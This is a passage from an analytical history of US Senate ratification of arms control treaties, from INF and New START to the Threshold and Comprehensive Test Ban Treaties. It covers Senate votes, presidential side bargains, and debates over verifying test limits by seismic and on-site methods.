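Because the condition dealt only with the President and the Senate, Reagan could accept it without needing Soviet agreement or reopening the negotiations. The Heritage Foundation's *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty* describes conditions as what the Senate demands in return for its consent. The committee approved the treaty by 17 votes to 2 on 30 March, 65 days after receiving it.

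### INF: clearing up the inspections with Moscow

The INF Treaty required the two countries to destroy about 2,611 missiles and to admit each other's inspectors. In the spring of 1988 Soviet technical experts interpreted some of the inspection rules more narrowly than the Americans did. Byrd had planned to open the floor debate on 9 May, but he postponed it. Boren listed four unresolved problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Senate Democrats Want 4 INF Pact Issues Clarified Before Ratification Vote*:

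- The two sides had no firm definition of a weapons delivery vehicle.
- The United States might not be able to verify whether the Soviet Union had "futuristic weapons" that the treaty banned.
- Soviet officials seemed to dispute some of the rules for on-site inspections.
- The administration might not have committed itself firmly enough to modernising surveillance satellites.

The United States could deal with the satellites on its own, but Nunn also wanted both governments to sign a side agreement confirming that the ban covered weapons using future technologies.

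By then, the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz, Shevardnadze to Meet on Treaty* reported, the two governments had nine unresolved verification issues. One was whether the smallest item that inspectors could examine was a whole missile, as the Soviets said, or each stage of one, as the Americans said. Senate leaders decided to hold the treaty until diplomats settled these issues, and the White House publicly supported the delay.

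Shultz met the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in Geneva on 11 May, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. Much of their discussion of the treaty concerned the SS-20, a missile it banned. The same Soviet factory made the SS-25, a very similar-looking missile with a longer range, which the treaty allowed. The Americans worried that an SS-20 could leave the factory inside a container designed for an SS-25. The ministers agreed that American inspectors could X-ray the larger containers.

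They also produced a document on futuristic weapons meant to persuade Nunn, according to The Harvard Crimson. Shevardnadze said afterwards that the differences had been "very serious problems that required political decisions". On 12 May the Senate's Republican leader, Bob Dole, welcomed the first reports from Geneva in a press release, *INF Closer to Senate Consideration* (1988).

On 16 May Shultz and his negotiators spent several hours explaining the details to senators. The Los Angeles Times' *Way Clear for Final Senate Debate on INF Pact* reported that all three committees then recommended in writing that the Senate go ahead, and that Byrd cleared the schedule. Byrd had in effect let Nunn and Boren block the start of the debate, although their committees had no formal say over the resolution.

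Byrd's postponement lasted only a week and may well have saved time overall. The talks in Geneva had settled the main doubts, so senators had less reason to amend the treaty's text. An amendment could have left the two leaders without ratification documents to exchange in Moscow.

### INF: nine days on the floor

Reagan was due to meet Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow on 29 May, and both governments hoped to exchange instruments of ratification there. Byrd said the Senate would not be bound by that date but promised to move quickly. Officials had feared that election-year politics would delay the vote until 1989, and the Foreign Service Journal credits the summit with preventing that delay.

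Jesse Helms led the opposition. On 23 May he tried to postpone the exchange of instruments until the President certified that Soviet reports on the SS-20 were accurate. The Senate set his amendment aside by 81 votes to 13, as Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572* shows. Two days later, according to Voteview, the Senate voted 89 to 9 against another Helms amendment, which would have let a party withdraw if the other had given false information. Byrd prepared to use cloture to force an end to the debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*.

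The Biden Condition was more closely contested. Senator Arlen Specter argued that it violated both the Constitution and international law. Opponents also warned that if officials had described an obligation too strictly to the Senate, the condition could hold the United States to the strict version while the Soviet Union followed a looser one. Senator Pete Wilson proposed that no interpretation should bind the United States unless it also bound the Soviet Union.

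The Foreign Relations Committee answered that an administration should explain a treaty accurately in the first place. If the two versions conflicted, the United States could negotiate or withdraw. Biden and Ritch add that Sofaer and his allies never found a real example of the problem.

Byrd hinted that he would block the final vote if Republicans kept trying to weaken the condition. The threat was credible because Republicans did not want to embarrass their own President in Moscow. The Senate rejected two amendments from Specter, by 67 to 30 and 64 to 33. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* reported that 20 Republicans backed the condition.

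The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May, two days before the summit. Supporters had expected about ten votes against it, but only four Republicans and one Democrat voted no. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), Reagan thanked the leaders of both parties but said he still had doubts about whether the condition was constitutional.

The treaty was before the Senate for 123 days. The committee voted after 65 days, Byrd agreed to start the debate 47 days later, and the Senate held its final vote 11 days after that. The Los Angeles Times gave Senate Democrats most of the credit for the timing and described the Biden Condition as what the administration had conceded in exchange.

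### Side bargains: the ABM Treaty, the Moscow Treaty and New START

Besides accepting conditions, Presidents win votes by making promises outside the resolution of ratification. For arms treaties, these promises usually involve military spending. Kreps and colleagues suggest that this is because a senator who endorses a treaty has to argue that it is safe, and a favour unrelated to defence would make that argument less believable. More money for weapons that the treaty does not limit, however, looks like a precaution.

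**The ABM Treaty** went to a Senate with a Democratic majority in 1972, but Richard Nixon worried more about senators who thought he had conceded too much. Before leaving for the Moscow summit, he told Henry Kissinger that the priority was "to talk to the hawks".

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, made a late demand for new weapons, and the administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Kissinger later wrote that the administration had been determined to take these steps anyway, so Nixon conceded little. Nixon also backed a demand from Henry Jackson, a leading Democratic hawk, that any later agreement on offensive weapons give the two countries equal limits.

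**The Moscow Treaty** needed almost no bargaining. Senator John Kerry complained that it had no verification system of its own. The administration answered that inspections under the 1991 START I treaty would be enough, and General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, endorsed the Moscow Treaty. The Senate voted 50 to 45 to reject Kerry's attempt to strengthen verification, then approved the treaty unanimously after two days of debate. Even so, it had spent more than twice as long in the Senate as the INF Treaty.

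New START required a much larger bargain. When Barack Obama submitted it in May 2010, he promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons, more than he said he would have preferred. Republican senators relied on Jon Kyl, a long-standing critic of arms control, to negotiate for them. The administration contacted him at least thirty times.

After Republicans made large gains in the November elections, Obama added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion over ten years. Kyl still refused to support the treaty. Obama kept the offer in place and turned to Bob Corker, another Republican senator. Obama also won endorsements from former Republican secretaries of state and from the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Four days before the vote, he assured senators in a letter that the treaty would not limit missile defences.

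These promises can weaken a treaty's effect, since spending on other weapons grows while the treaty reduces one kind. Moscow does not seem to have objected to them over New START, but another government could reasonably refuse to accept limits if American approval depended on a build-up of other weapons.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention: 1,248 days

Clinton submitted the convention in November 1993, and the Senate held hearings on it between 1994 and 1996, according to Woolf. Its supporters, still unsure they had enough votes, then postponed the floor vote until after the 1996 presidential election.

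Republicans won the Senate in the 1994 elections, and Helms, who had led the fight against INF, became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and gained control of the calendar. His opposition cannot explain the whole delay, because Democrats had controlled the committee for the first thirteen months and had not brought the treaty to a vote either.

The Senate consented in April 1997 with nearly 30 conditions on how the United States would carry out the convention. Floor debate lasted only two days, so a shortage of debating time can explain little of the delay. For most of the 1,248 days, supporters had neither a secure majority nor a chairman who wanted to help them.

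### Which explanations fit the cases

| Treaty | Days in the Senate | President at the vote | Committee chair | Nearest deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | 51 | Republican | Supporter | None | 88–2 |
| INF | 123 | Republican | Supporter | Summit, 2 days after the vote | 93–5 |
| Moscow | 259 | Republican | Supporters from both parties | None | 95–0 |
| New START | 223 | Democrat | Supporter | End of the Congress, 12 days after the vote | 71–26 |
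| Chemical Weapons | 1,248 | Democrat | Supporter, then opponent | Entry into force, 5 days after the vote | 74–26 |

Deadlines have the clearest effect on when the Senate votes. The Senate approved the INF Treaty, New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention each less than two weeks before an important date. The Moscow Treaty had no such date, and the Senate took months to approve it, although no senator voted against it.

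But a deadline speeds approval only if the people who control the Senate calendar care about missing it. American inspections in Russia under START I ended in December 2009, and the Senate did not approve New START, which would restore inspections, for another year. The Moscow summit was a more effective deadline in 1988 because Reagan wanted the ceremony, and Democrats could use his impatience to win the Biden Condition. The Senate also approved the ABM Treaty quickly, without a deadline.

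**A cooperative chair** seems nearly essential. Supporters chaired the committee for all four of the faster treaties. But a cooperative chair is not enough, as the first year of the Chemical Weapons Convention shows.

**Settled verification** removes a reason for delay but does not by itself make approval fast. The INF Treaty had unusually intrusive inspections, and Senate consideration stopped for a week while diplomats clarified them. The Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own and passed unanimously when relations with Russia were good. New START had a new inspection system, which gave senators more to examine.

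**Military endorsement** does not separate the fast treaties from the slow ones. The Joint Chiefs supported the ABM and Moscow treaties, but also SALT II, which never reached a vote. Kreps and colleagues conclude that a President needs the Chiefs' support but cannot rely on it alone.

These are only five cases, and several of the explanations overlap. Reagan had a summit, a friendly committee and a conservative reputation, so it is impossible to say exactly how much each contributed.

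### Do hawkish presidents win approval more easily?

Many people believe that only a President with a reputation for toughness can make peace with a rival. The usual example is Nixon, a strong anti-communist who visited China in 1972. Kreps and colleagues tested a version of this idea with a mathematical model and four treaties.

In the model, each politician weighs spending at home against power abroad:

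U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here *m* is the share of national resources the United States spends on its military, *f* is the share its rival spends, and *g* measures how much the politician values an advantage over the rival. Hawks have a higher *g* than doves.

The President knows whether the rival is likely to keep its promises, but the senator whose vote decides the outcome does not. A hawkish President would sign a treaty only if it was safe, so the signature reassures that senator. A signature from a sufficiently dovish President is much weaker evidence that the treaty is safe, because that President would want to cut weapons even if the rival was going to cheat.

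A dovish President can solve this problem by getting an endorsement from a hawkish senator who understands the subject. The senator can demand something in return, such as higher military spending. The endorsement is still useful when everyone knows about the deal, because the senator would have demanded far more to support an unsafe treaty. The paper calls the President's extra concession a "ratification premium".

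In a comparison of two pairs of treaties, Nixon and George W. Bush won approval for theirs with few painful concessions, while Jimmy Carter and Obama faced much higher demands. Carter had planned to raise defence spending by 3 per cent for SALT II. Senator Sam Nunn and two colleagues asked for 4 to 5 per cent, and in December 1979 Carter offered about 4. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and no bargain could then save the treaty.

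The pattern fits the theory, but the comparison has weaknesses. Relations with Moscow were worse in 1979 and 2010 than when Nixon and Bush submitted their treaties, so senators had other reasons to hesitate. Party loyalty is another problem because, as the authors acknowledge, a senator who distrusts a treaty and one who wants to deny the other party a success may vote the same way. Across all the major treaties in their list, Democratic and Republican presidents did not differ significantly in how often they won approval.

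The theory also deals mainly with the concessions a President must make to win approval, and only slightly with speed. Bush's treaty spent 36 days longer in the Senate than Obama's. The fastest approval since 1963 took 47 days and was for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed by John F. Kennedy, a Democrat. A hawkish reputation may help a President win more votes with fewer concessions without making the Senate act sooner.

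Survey experiments can separate the effects of a President's reputation from those of events abroad. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) found that hawks have an advantage with the public when they try to improve relations with an enemy. In a study that Mattes and Weeks (2018) describe, a representative sample of 1,200 Americans read about an imaginary President dealing with China in 2027. The researchers randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the sample read that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises there, and the rest that he had left American policy unchanged.

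The conciliatory policy raised disapproval of a dove by 35 percentage points but of a hawk by only 12. Participants then learned how China had responded. If China took advantage of the gesture, both kinds of President lost support, and the dove lost more. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk was more popular than if he had done nothing, but the dove was still less popular.

The experiment measured whether people approved of a President, which is quite different from how senators vote on a treaty. Voters often know little about arms agreements. In a December 2010 Pew poll that Kreps and colleagues cite, 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START just before the Senate voted on it. But public opinion may matter more for an agreement with China on a technology that people use every day.

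Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that the advantage also depends on having voters to persuade. Reagan's reputation helped him win support in the United States, but Gorbachev was a dove who did not face competitive elections and had more freedom to pursue an agreement. By the same reasoning, a hawkish American president might more easily win support at home for a deal with China, but would still need a leader in Beijing who wanted one.

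## The Threshold Test Ban Treaty: why approval took sixteen years

Diplomats settled the Senate's doubts about INF inspections within weeks, but doubts about verifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty lasted for fourteen years. The treaty bars the United States and the Soviet Union from conducting underground nuclear weapons tests with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Negotiators wrote it in five weeks in 1974. It was before the Senate for most of the next sixteen years, but the choices of successive presidents explain more of the delay.

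### Five weeks in Moscow

Edward Ifft, deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that Washington sent the team to Moscow for "a few days" of "technical discussions". Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev were due to meet there in July. They had hoped to agree on long-range weapons, but neither had a consensus at home on what to give up. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that both leaders wanted a quick test treaty to show that the summit had succeeded.

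The head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, but Nixon proposed 100 at the summit. Before the Soviets could reply, Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 because the Secretary of Defense insisted on it. The limit would not apply until 31 March 1976, so both countries had almost two years to test larger warheads. The director of Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, later testified that these tests gave the United States the data it needed for its new MX and Trident II warheads.

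Peaceful nuclear explosions were harder to deal with. The Soviet Union used them for excavation and for putting out oil-well fires, but the device could be the same as a weapon, so either country could have tested a warhead and claimed the explosion was peaceful. Shortly before the summit, Ifft and a colleague agreed with a Soviet negotiator, Roland Timerbaev, to recommend a separate treaty. None of them had instructions to do so, but both governments accepted the idea.

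This saved the summit, but the Threshold Test Ban Treaty then had to wait for a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. Talks on the companion began on 7 October 1974, according to the State Department's *Treaty Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet*, and lasted until May 1976. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty limits each explosion to 150 kilotons and a group of explosions to a total of 1,500. The two treaties avoid arguments about intentions by counting any explosion at a declared weapons test site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful. Ifft notes that by then both countries had lost interest in large peaceful explosions, so they hardly used the companion treaty.

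### Carter and Reagan

Gerald Ford submitted both treaties less than six months before he left office. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977) contains the hearings that followed. Many senators doubted that distant seismic instruments could measure Soviet tests accurately, Woolf writes, and the Senate called for negotiations on more direct monitoring but did not vote on the treaties.

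President Jimmy Carter wanted to ban all nuclear tests and opened talks on a comprehensive ban in 1977. His administration saw little value in a 150-kiloton limit and feared that opponents would attach conditions to the Senate's consent that would block a full ban. Van der Vink and Paine write that Carter withdrew the two treaties from the Senate. But a Senate calendar from September 1990 still lists them under their original 1976 number, so he probably set them aside without formally asking for them back.

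Ronald Reagan opposed a full ban and ended those talks in 1982. His administration said the two older treaties needed better verification and repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. The Senate held more hearings in January 1987 but again did not complete its approval.

Ifft adds that the treaties never had many supporters in the United States. People who favoured testing saw them as a step towards a full ban, while many arms control advocates thought they would delay one.

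Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. Reagan declined, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Reagan had meanwhile offered to negotiate further limits on testing step by step if the two governments first fixed verification of the existing treaties. Gorbachev agreed, and talks began in November 1987.

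### Working out the size of an explosion

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves that instruments thousands of kilometres away can detect. Analysts convert the size of the waves into a magnitude on a logarithmic scale. They then estimate the yield with a formula based on earlier explosions of known yield.

The right formula for estimating an explosion's yield from its seismic waves depends on the rock. Hot rock deep beneath the Nevada test site weakens the waves, while the cooler rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lets more of their energy through. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looks larger than an identical one in Nevada. The United States had seen this effect in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

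Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site:

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log Y

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log Y

Here *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is base 10. The US government's formulas were classified, but these show how the problem arose.

Suppose the Soviet Union tests a weapon of exactly 150 kilotons, the largest the treaty allows. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is:

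m = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.082

An analyst who applies the Nevada formula to that magnitude gets:

log Y = (6.082 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.669, so Y = 467 kilotons

A legal test appears to have three times the permitted yield. To correct for the difference between the sites, the analyst has to subtract about 0.4 from the magnitude before using the Nevada formula. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reports that the government accepted the need for a correction in 1977 but set it at only 0.2, although the evidence supported at least 0.4. In this example, subtracting 0.2 gives an estimated yield of 264 kilotons, which still looks like a serious violation.

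Van der Vink and Paine explain that the Air Force's scientific panel chose a low correction to avoid underestimating the yields of Soviet tests. This choice made overestimates more likely, and they blame it for the charges of cheating.

Even with the right correction, individual seismic estimates of yield vary. American officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Analysts could narrow this range by combining measurements from different types of seismic wave, or by calibrating the site with explosions of known yield.

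| Method | Uncertainty factor | Likely readings for a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| One type of wave | 2 | 75 to 300 kilotons |
| Three types of wave | 1.5 | 100 to 225 kilotons |
| Several types of wave at a calibrated site | 1.3 | 115 to 195 kilotons |

Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than a one-in-forty chance of being measured at 150 or below. It was equally likely to be measured above 600, so a government that planned to cheat could not rely on measurement errors to hide a violation.

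Congress's research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, reviewed the evidence in May 1988. With a low correction for the rock, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the limit. By the same method, roughly as many American tests appeared to exceed it. When a country tests right at a limit, about half of those tests will appear slightly over it, so the agency looked at the whole pattern and found it consistent with Soviet compliance.

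Some doubt remained about whether the Soviet Union had kept to the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh applied a larger correction of 0.45 and still calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for five large Soviet tests, although they thought small errors in the method could explain the excess. Ifft, writing after the Cold War, knew of no proof either way.

The 1974 treaty would have reduced this uncertainty by requiring each country to give the other the yields of two tests in each geologically distinct part of its test site, along with details of the rock. But this exchange would happen only on ratification, so senators who wanted better measurements before approving the treaty could not get the data needed to make them. The two governments exchanged the data in June 1988, before either had ratified.

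### Measuring the shock wave with a cable

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests on site with a method called CORRTEX. It works in four steps:

1. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it.
2. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave moves outwards and crushes the cable, making it shorter.
3. Instruments on the surface measure how quickly the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave.
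4. Analysts estimate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock, since a larger explosion produces a faster shock wave.

The administration predicted that the cable method would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. But near the 150-kiloton limit, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic instruments could match the cable's accuracy once the site had been calibrated.

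Weapons scientists from both countries joined the Geneva talks in 1987, and the two governments agreed to compare measurement methods at each other's test sites, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Reagan said that day, in a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and should persuade Moscow to accept its routine use.

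The Nevada results were awkward for the administration. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismic instruments had measured it at 140 kilotons. American officials insisted that the test was within the limit, which is consistent with a reading of 160 if the method can be wrong by a factor of 1.3. But they had treated similar readings of Soviet tests as signs of cheating.

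Van der Vink and Paine suspect that the administration chose CORRTEX partly to delay a full test ban. The method needs advance preparation at a known site, so it cannot detect a secret test. They quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that some people in the government regarded such limitations "as virtues" because talks about them would slow progress towards a ban. The White House also rejected a 1987 proposal from members of Congress for twelve seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no data from there. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaigning group that had installed its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But Gaffney opposed a test ban, which makes his account harder to dismiss.

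George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols for both treaties on 1 June 1990. For the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the main terms were:

- Each country had to notify the other of every test in advance.
- The other country could use the cable method on tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons.
- It could send inspectors to tests above 35 kilotons.
- It could record specified tests at three seismic stations inside the testing country.

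The Foreign Relations Committee held three days of hearings between July and September and reported both treaties on 14 September, and the Senate approved them eleven days later. Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 562* (1990) records a vote of 98 to 0 on the companion treaty, and the Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty by the same vote. Bush signed the American instruments of ratification on 8 December, as he announced in his *Statement on the Ratification of Soviet Union-United States Nuclear Testing Limitation Agreements* (1990). Both treaties entered into force on 11 December.

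### Observing the limit without the treaty

In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union separately announced that they would keep their tests to 150 kilotons or less until they ratified the treaty. These pledges were political, so neither country had a treaty obligation to observe the exact limit. Over the next fourteen years the United States conducted about 220 underground nuclear explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

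The pledges did not cover the treaty's verification terms, so neither country had to announce its tests, confine them to declared sites or hand over the data needed for calibration. Ifft calls the arrangement "bizarre" because both governments had agreed that these terms were essential for monitoring the limit.

The Soviet Union carried out two tests in July 1976. Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, warned him in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that a final estimate of their size would take several weeks. Collecting the recordings from American monitoring stations had sometimes taken sixty days by itself. Scowcroft expected the exchange of data to help once the treaties were in force. In the meantime, the administration told Moscow in a note that it would observe the limits and expected the Soviet Union to do the same.

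Because designers cannot predict a test's yield exactly, the two governments had agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, although either side could ask for consultations. The Federation of American Scientists' history, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, gives the full text. But without calibration, nobody could tell a slight breach from a large one, or from a legal test whose measured yield was too high. The Carter administration privately protested about several tests, and Moscow rejected the complaints.

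### Who caused the delay

| Period | Days | What had to happen next | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1974 to May 1976 | 695 | Agreement on the companion treaty | Both governments |
| May to July 1976 | 62 | Transmittal | Ford |
| July 1976 to January 1977 | 175 | Hearings and a vote | The Senate |
| January 1977 to January 1981 | 1,461 | A presidential push for approval | Carter |
| January 1981 to November 1987 | About 2,490 | A start to new verification talks | Mainly Reagan |
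| November 1987 to June 1990 | About 930 | Agreement on new protocols | Both governments |
| June 1990 | 27 | Transmittal of the protocols | Bush |
| June to September 1990 | 89 | Hearings and a vote | The Senate |
| September to December 1990 | 77 | Ratification and exchange | Both governments |

By this count, presidents account for about two-thirds of the sixteen years and joint negotiations for just over a quarter. The Senate accounts for about 4 per cent, although the treaty was pending there for 86 per cent of the time.

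That figure understates the Senate's influence. Senators could have voted while Carter or Reagan was President, and their doubts in 1977 gave both men a reason not to press for approval. Carter might have asked for a vote if he had not feared the conditions opponents would attach. But the Senate approved the treaties within three months in 1990, when a President wanted them and had answered its objection.

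The Soviet Union shares responsibility for the time spent negotiating and did not ratify early, but it does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Brezhnev accepted on-site inspections for peaceful explosions in 1976. During Carter's talks on a full test ban, the Soviet Union also accepted an American proposal for a seismic station at Obninsk. The United States then decided it could not supply the equipment because it had restricted technology exports after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

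### Was the better treaty worth the wait?

In the Heritage Foundation paper *India's Nuclear Tests Show Folly of Rushing Test Ban Treaty*, Spring (1998) says that the new protocols resolved the doubts that had held up the two treaties, and argues more generally that the Senate is often right to take its time over arms control. Woolf reports that most analysts think the protocols made the United States more confident that it could verify the limit. The 1974 terms did not let either country measure the other's weapons tests on site. If the Senate had approved them in 1977, it would have had less leverage to demand such measurements.

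However, the delay also kept the original verification terms from taking effect. Ratification in the late 1970s would have produced calibration data and probably exposed the mistake in the American correction before it led to years of accusations. The data would still have helped, though the improvement might have been smaller than the Office of Technology Assessment's figures suggest, because analysts were still developing ways to combine different seismic waves and the United States would have had to trust the yields that Moscow declared.

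The limit was also becoming less important because more accurate missiles reduced the need for very large warheads, and designers had become better at predicting high yields from smaller tests. The evidence suggests that both countries broadly kept to 150 kilotons anyway, so the lack of verification probably harmed trust more than it affected compliance.

The case for waiting is weaker because the United States never used its new right to monitor Soviet tests. The last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990, 48 days before the treaty entered into force. Soviet inspectors monitored two American tests under the treaty before American testing stopped in 1992.

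## The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty: how a treaty was voted down

The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size, two years after receiving it. Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, on 24 September 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for it, 51 voted against it and one answered "present", leaving it 19 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had been before the Senate for fourteen years but passed with no votes against it.

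### Two years without a hearing

In January 1998 Jesse Helms, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, told Clinton that he would hold no hearings on the treaty until the Senate had received unrelated agreements, the 1997 amendments to the ABM Treaty and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

Daryl Kimball, who ran a coalition of groups campaigning for the test ban, describes what followed in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*. The White House hoped that the Duma would approve START II, which would allow Clinton to submit the ABM amendments and meet half of Helms's demand, but the Duma did not act. Clinton's impeachment, the war over Kosovo and a spying scandal at the weapons laboratories then took up the first half of 1999. The administration never appointed anyone to coordinate support for the treaty, and few people prepared for a vote because few expected one.

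On 20 July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking for hearings and a vote before an international conference on the treaty that autumn. Helms replied to one of them, Byron Dorgan, by suggesting that he ask the President for the Kyoto and ABM agreements. In September Dorgan threatened to hold up the Senate's other business.

During August and September, Senator Jon Kyl and James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of Defense, lobbied undecided Republicans to vote against the treaty. Kyl later said that 34 senators, enough to block it, had agreed by 14 September to vote no.

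The Democrats did not know this when their Senate leaders met Clinton's national security adviser on 22 September. They planned a non-binding resolution calling for hearings and a vote by the end of March 2000. They also discussed whether Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, might call a vote at short notice, but thought it unlikely.

### Twelve days

A week later Lott offered ten hours of debate and a vote by 7 October. The Democrats asked for more time, and on 1 October they accepted a vote as early as 12 October, with one amendment per party. The schedule needed unanimous consent, so any senator could have stopped it.

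According to Kimball, the Democrats agreed partly because they thought continued inaction could do as much damage as defeat. If the Senate did not vote in 1999, the presidential election would probably delay the treaty until the middle of 2001 or later. Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that if the treaty was going to fail, the world should at least know who was responsible.

Senators later disagreed about whether they had been given enough time. In the Congressional Record (1999) for the day of the vote, Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, counted days of hearings in the Foreign Relations Committee, while Helms counted hours of debate on the floor.

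| Treaty | Days of committee hearings | Hours of floor debate |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 5 | 6 |
| START I | 19 | 9.5 |
| START II | 8 | 6 |
| Chemical Weapons | 14 | 18 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 1 | 22 scheduled |

Both men were partly right. The floor debate was long by recent standards, though senators did not use all the scheduled hours, and other committees held six hearings on the treaty. But the Foreign Relations Committee, which normally negotiates the conditions that win over doubtful senators, held its only hearing after the Senate had taken the treaty away from it, and it wrote no report.

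By 5 October it was clear that the treaty would lose, and Lott and Daschle began to discuss postponing the vote. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* reports that Lott would agree only if Clinton requested the delay and promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton requested the delay in writing on 11 October but refused to make the promise.

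The next day Daschle offered not to seek a vote before 2001 except in "extraordinary circumstances", and Lott tentatively agreed. But changing the schedule also required unanimous consent, and Helms, Kyl and three other conservative senators said they would block any change. One of them, Bob Smith, told the Senate there was "no conservative victory" in a postponement, because it would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty.

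The Democrats had one option left that needed only a simple majority: defeating the motion to return to the treaty. The Senate had broken off the debate on 13 October to deal with a farm spending bill, so it had to vote to resume. If the motion failed, there would be no vote on the treaty that day. It passed 55 to 45, with every Democrat against it and everyone else in favour.

By the end of the day, 62 senators, including 24 Republicans, had signed a letter asking to postpone the treaty until the next Congress. All 24 Republicans voted for the motion to return to the treaty. If five of them had voted against it, the motion would have failed on a tie. The Arms Control Association reports that Lott had not approved of Republicans supporting the Democrats' manoeuvre, which turned the vote into a test of party loyalty.

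### Could anyone verify a ban on very small tests?

The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world and allows members to request on-site inspections. Kyl argued in the Congressional Record that a determined cheater could still escape detection.

The monitoring system was designed to detect explosions above about 1,000 tons of TNT. But a country can muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, such as one dug in a salt dome, a technique called decoupling. Kyl said this could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 70, so a 1,000-ton test would look like one of about 14 tons. He also said American designers could generally prove a new weapon with tests of 1,000 to 10,000 tons. A cheater could therefore benefit from a hidden test at the bottom of that range.

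After an event was detected, experts would have to agree that it was a nuclear explosion, and 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve an inspection. The inspected country could then close up to 50 square kilometres to the inspectors. Kyl concluded that the council would tend to approve inspections "in cases where they are needed least", because the evidence would already be clear.

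Senator Chuck Grassley added that the treaty does not define a nuclear test. The United States interpreted the treaty as banning any nuclear yield, but he said Russia did not.

Biden replied that the Senate had never insisted on perfect verification. It had approved the INF Treaty when American intelligence agencies could not agree on how many SS-20 missiles the Soviet Union had. Supporters also pointed out that the United States would have to watch for foreign tests with or without the treaty, and that the treaty would give it access to more than 30 stations in Russia and 11 in China.

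Their main answer was that any test small enough to escape detection would be too small to matter. Kimball writes that a test below a few hundred tons cannot show whether a two-stage thermonuclear weapon, the type in modern arsenals, will work properly.

That answer works well for ordinary small tests but less well for decoupled tests, which can be larger than they appear. Harry Reid, a Democrat who supported the treaty, accepted in the Congressional Record (1999) for 12 October that monitors might miss some of these. The risk depended on whether a country could dig a suitable cavity, stop radioactive debris from leaking out and keep the work secret. Helms quoted an American intelligence scientist who thought many countries could manage the first two.

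### Could the United States maintain its weapons without testing?

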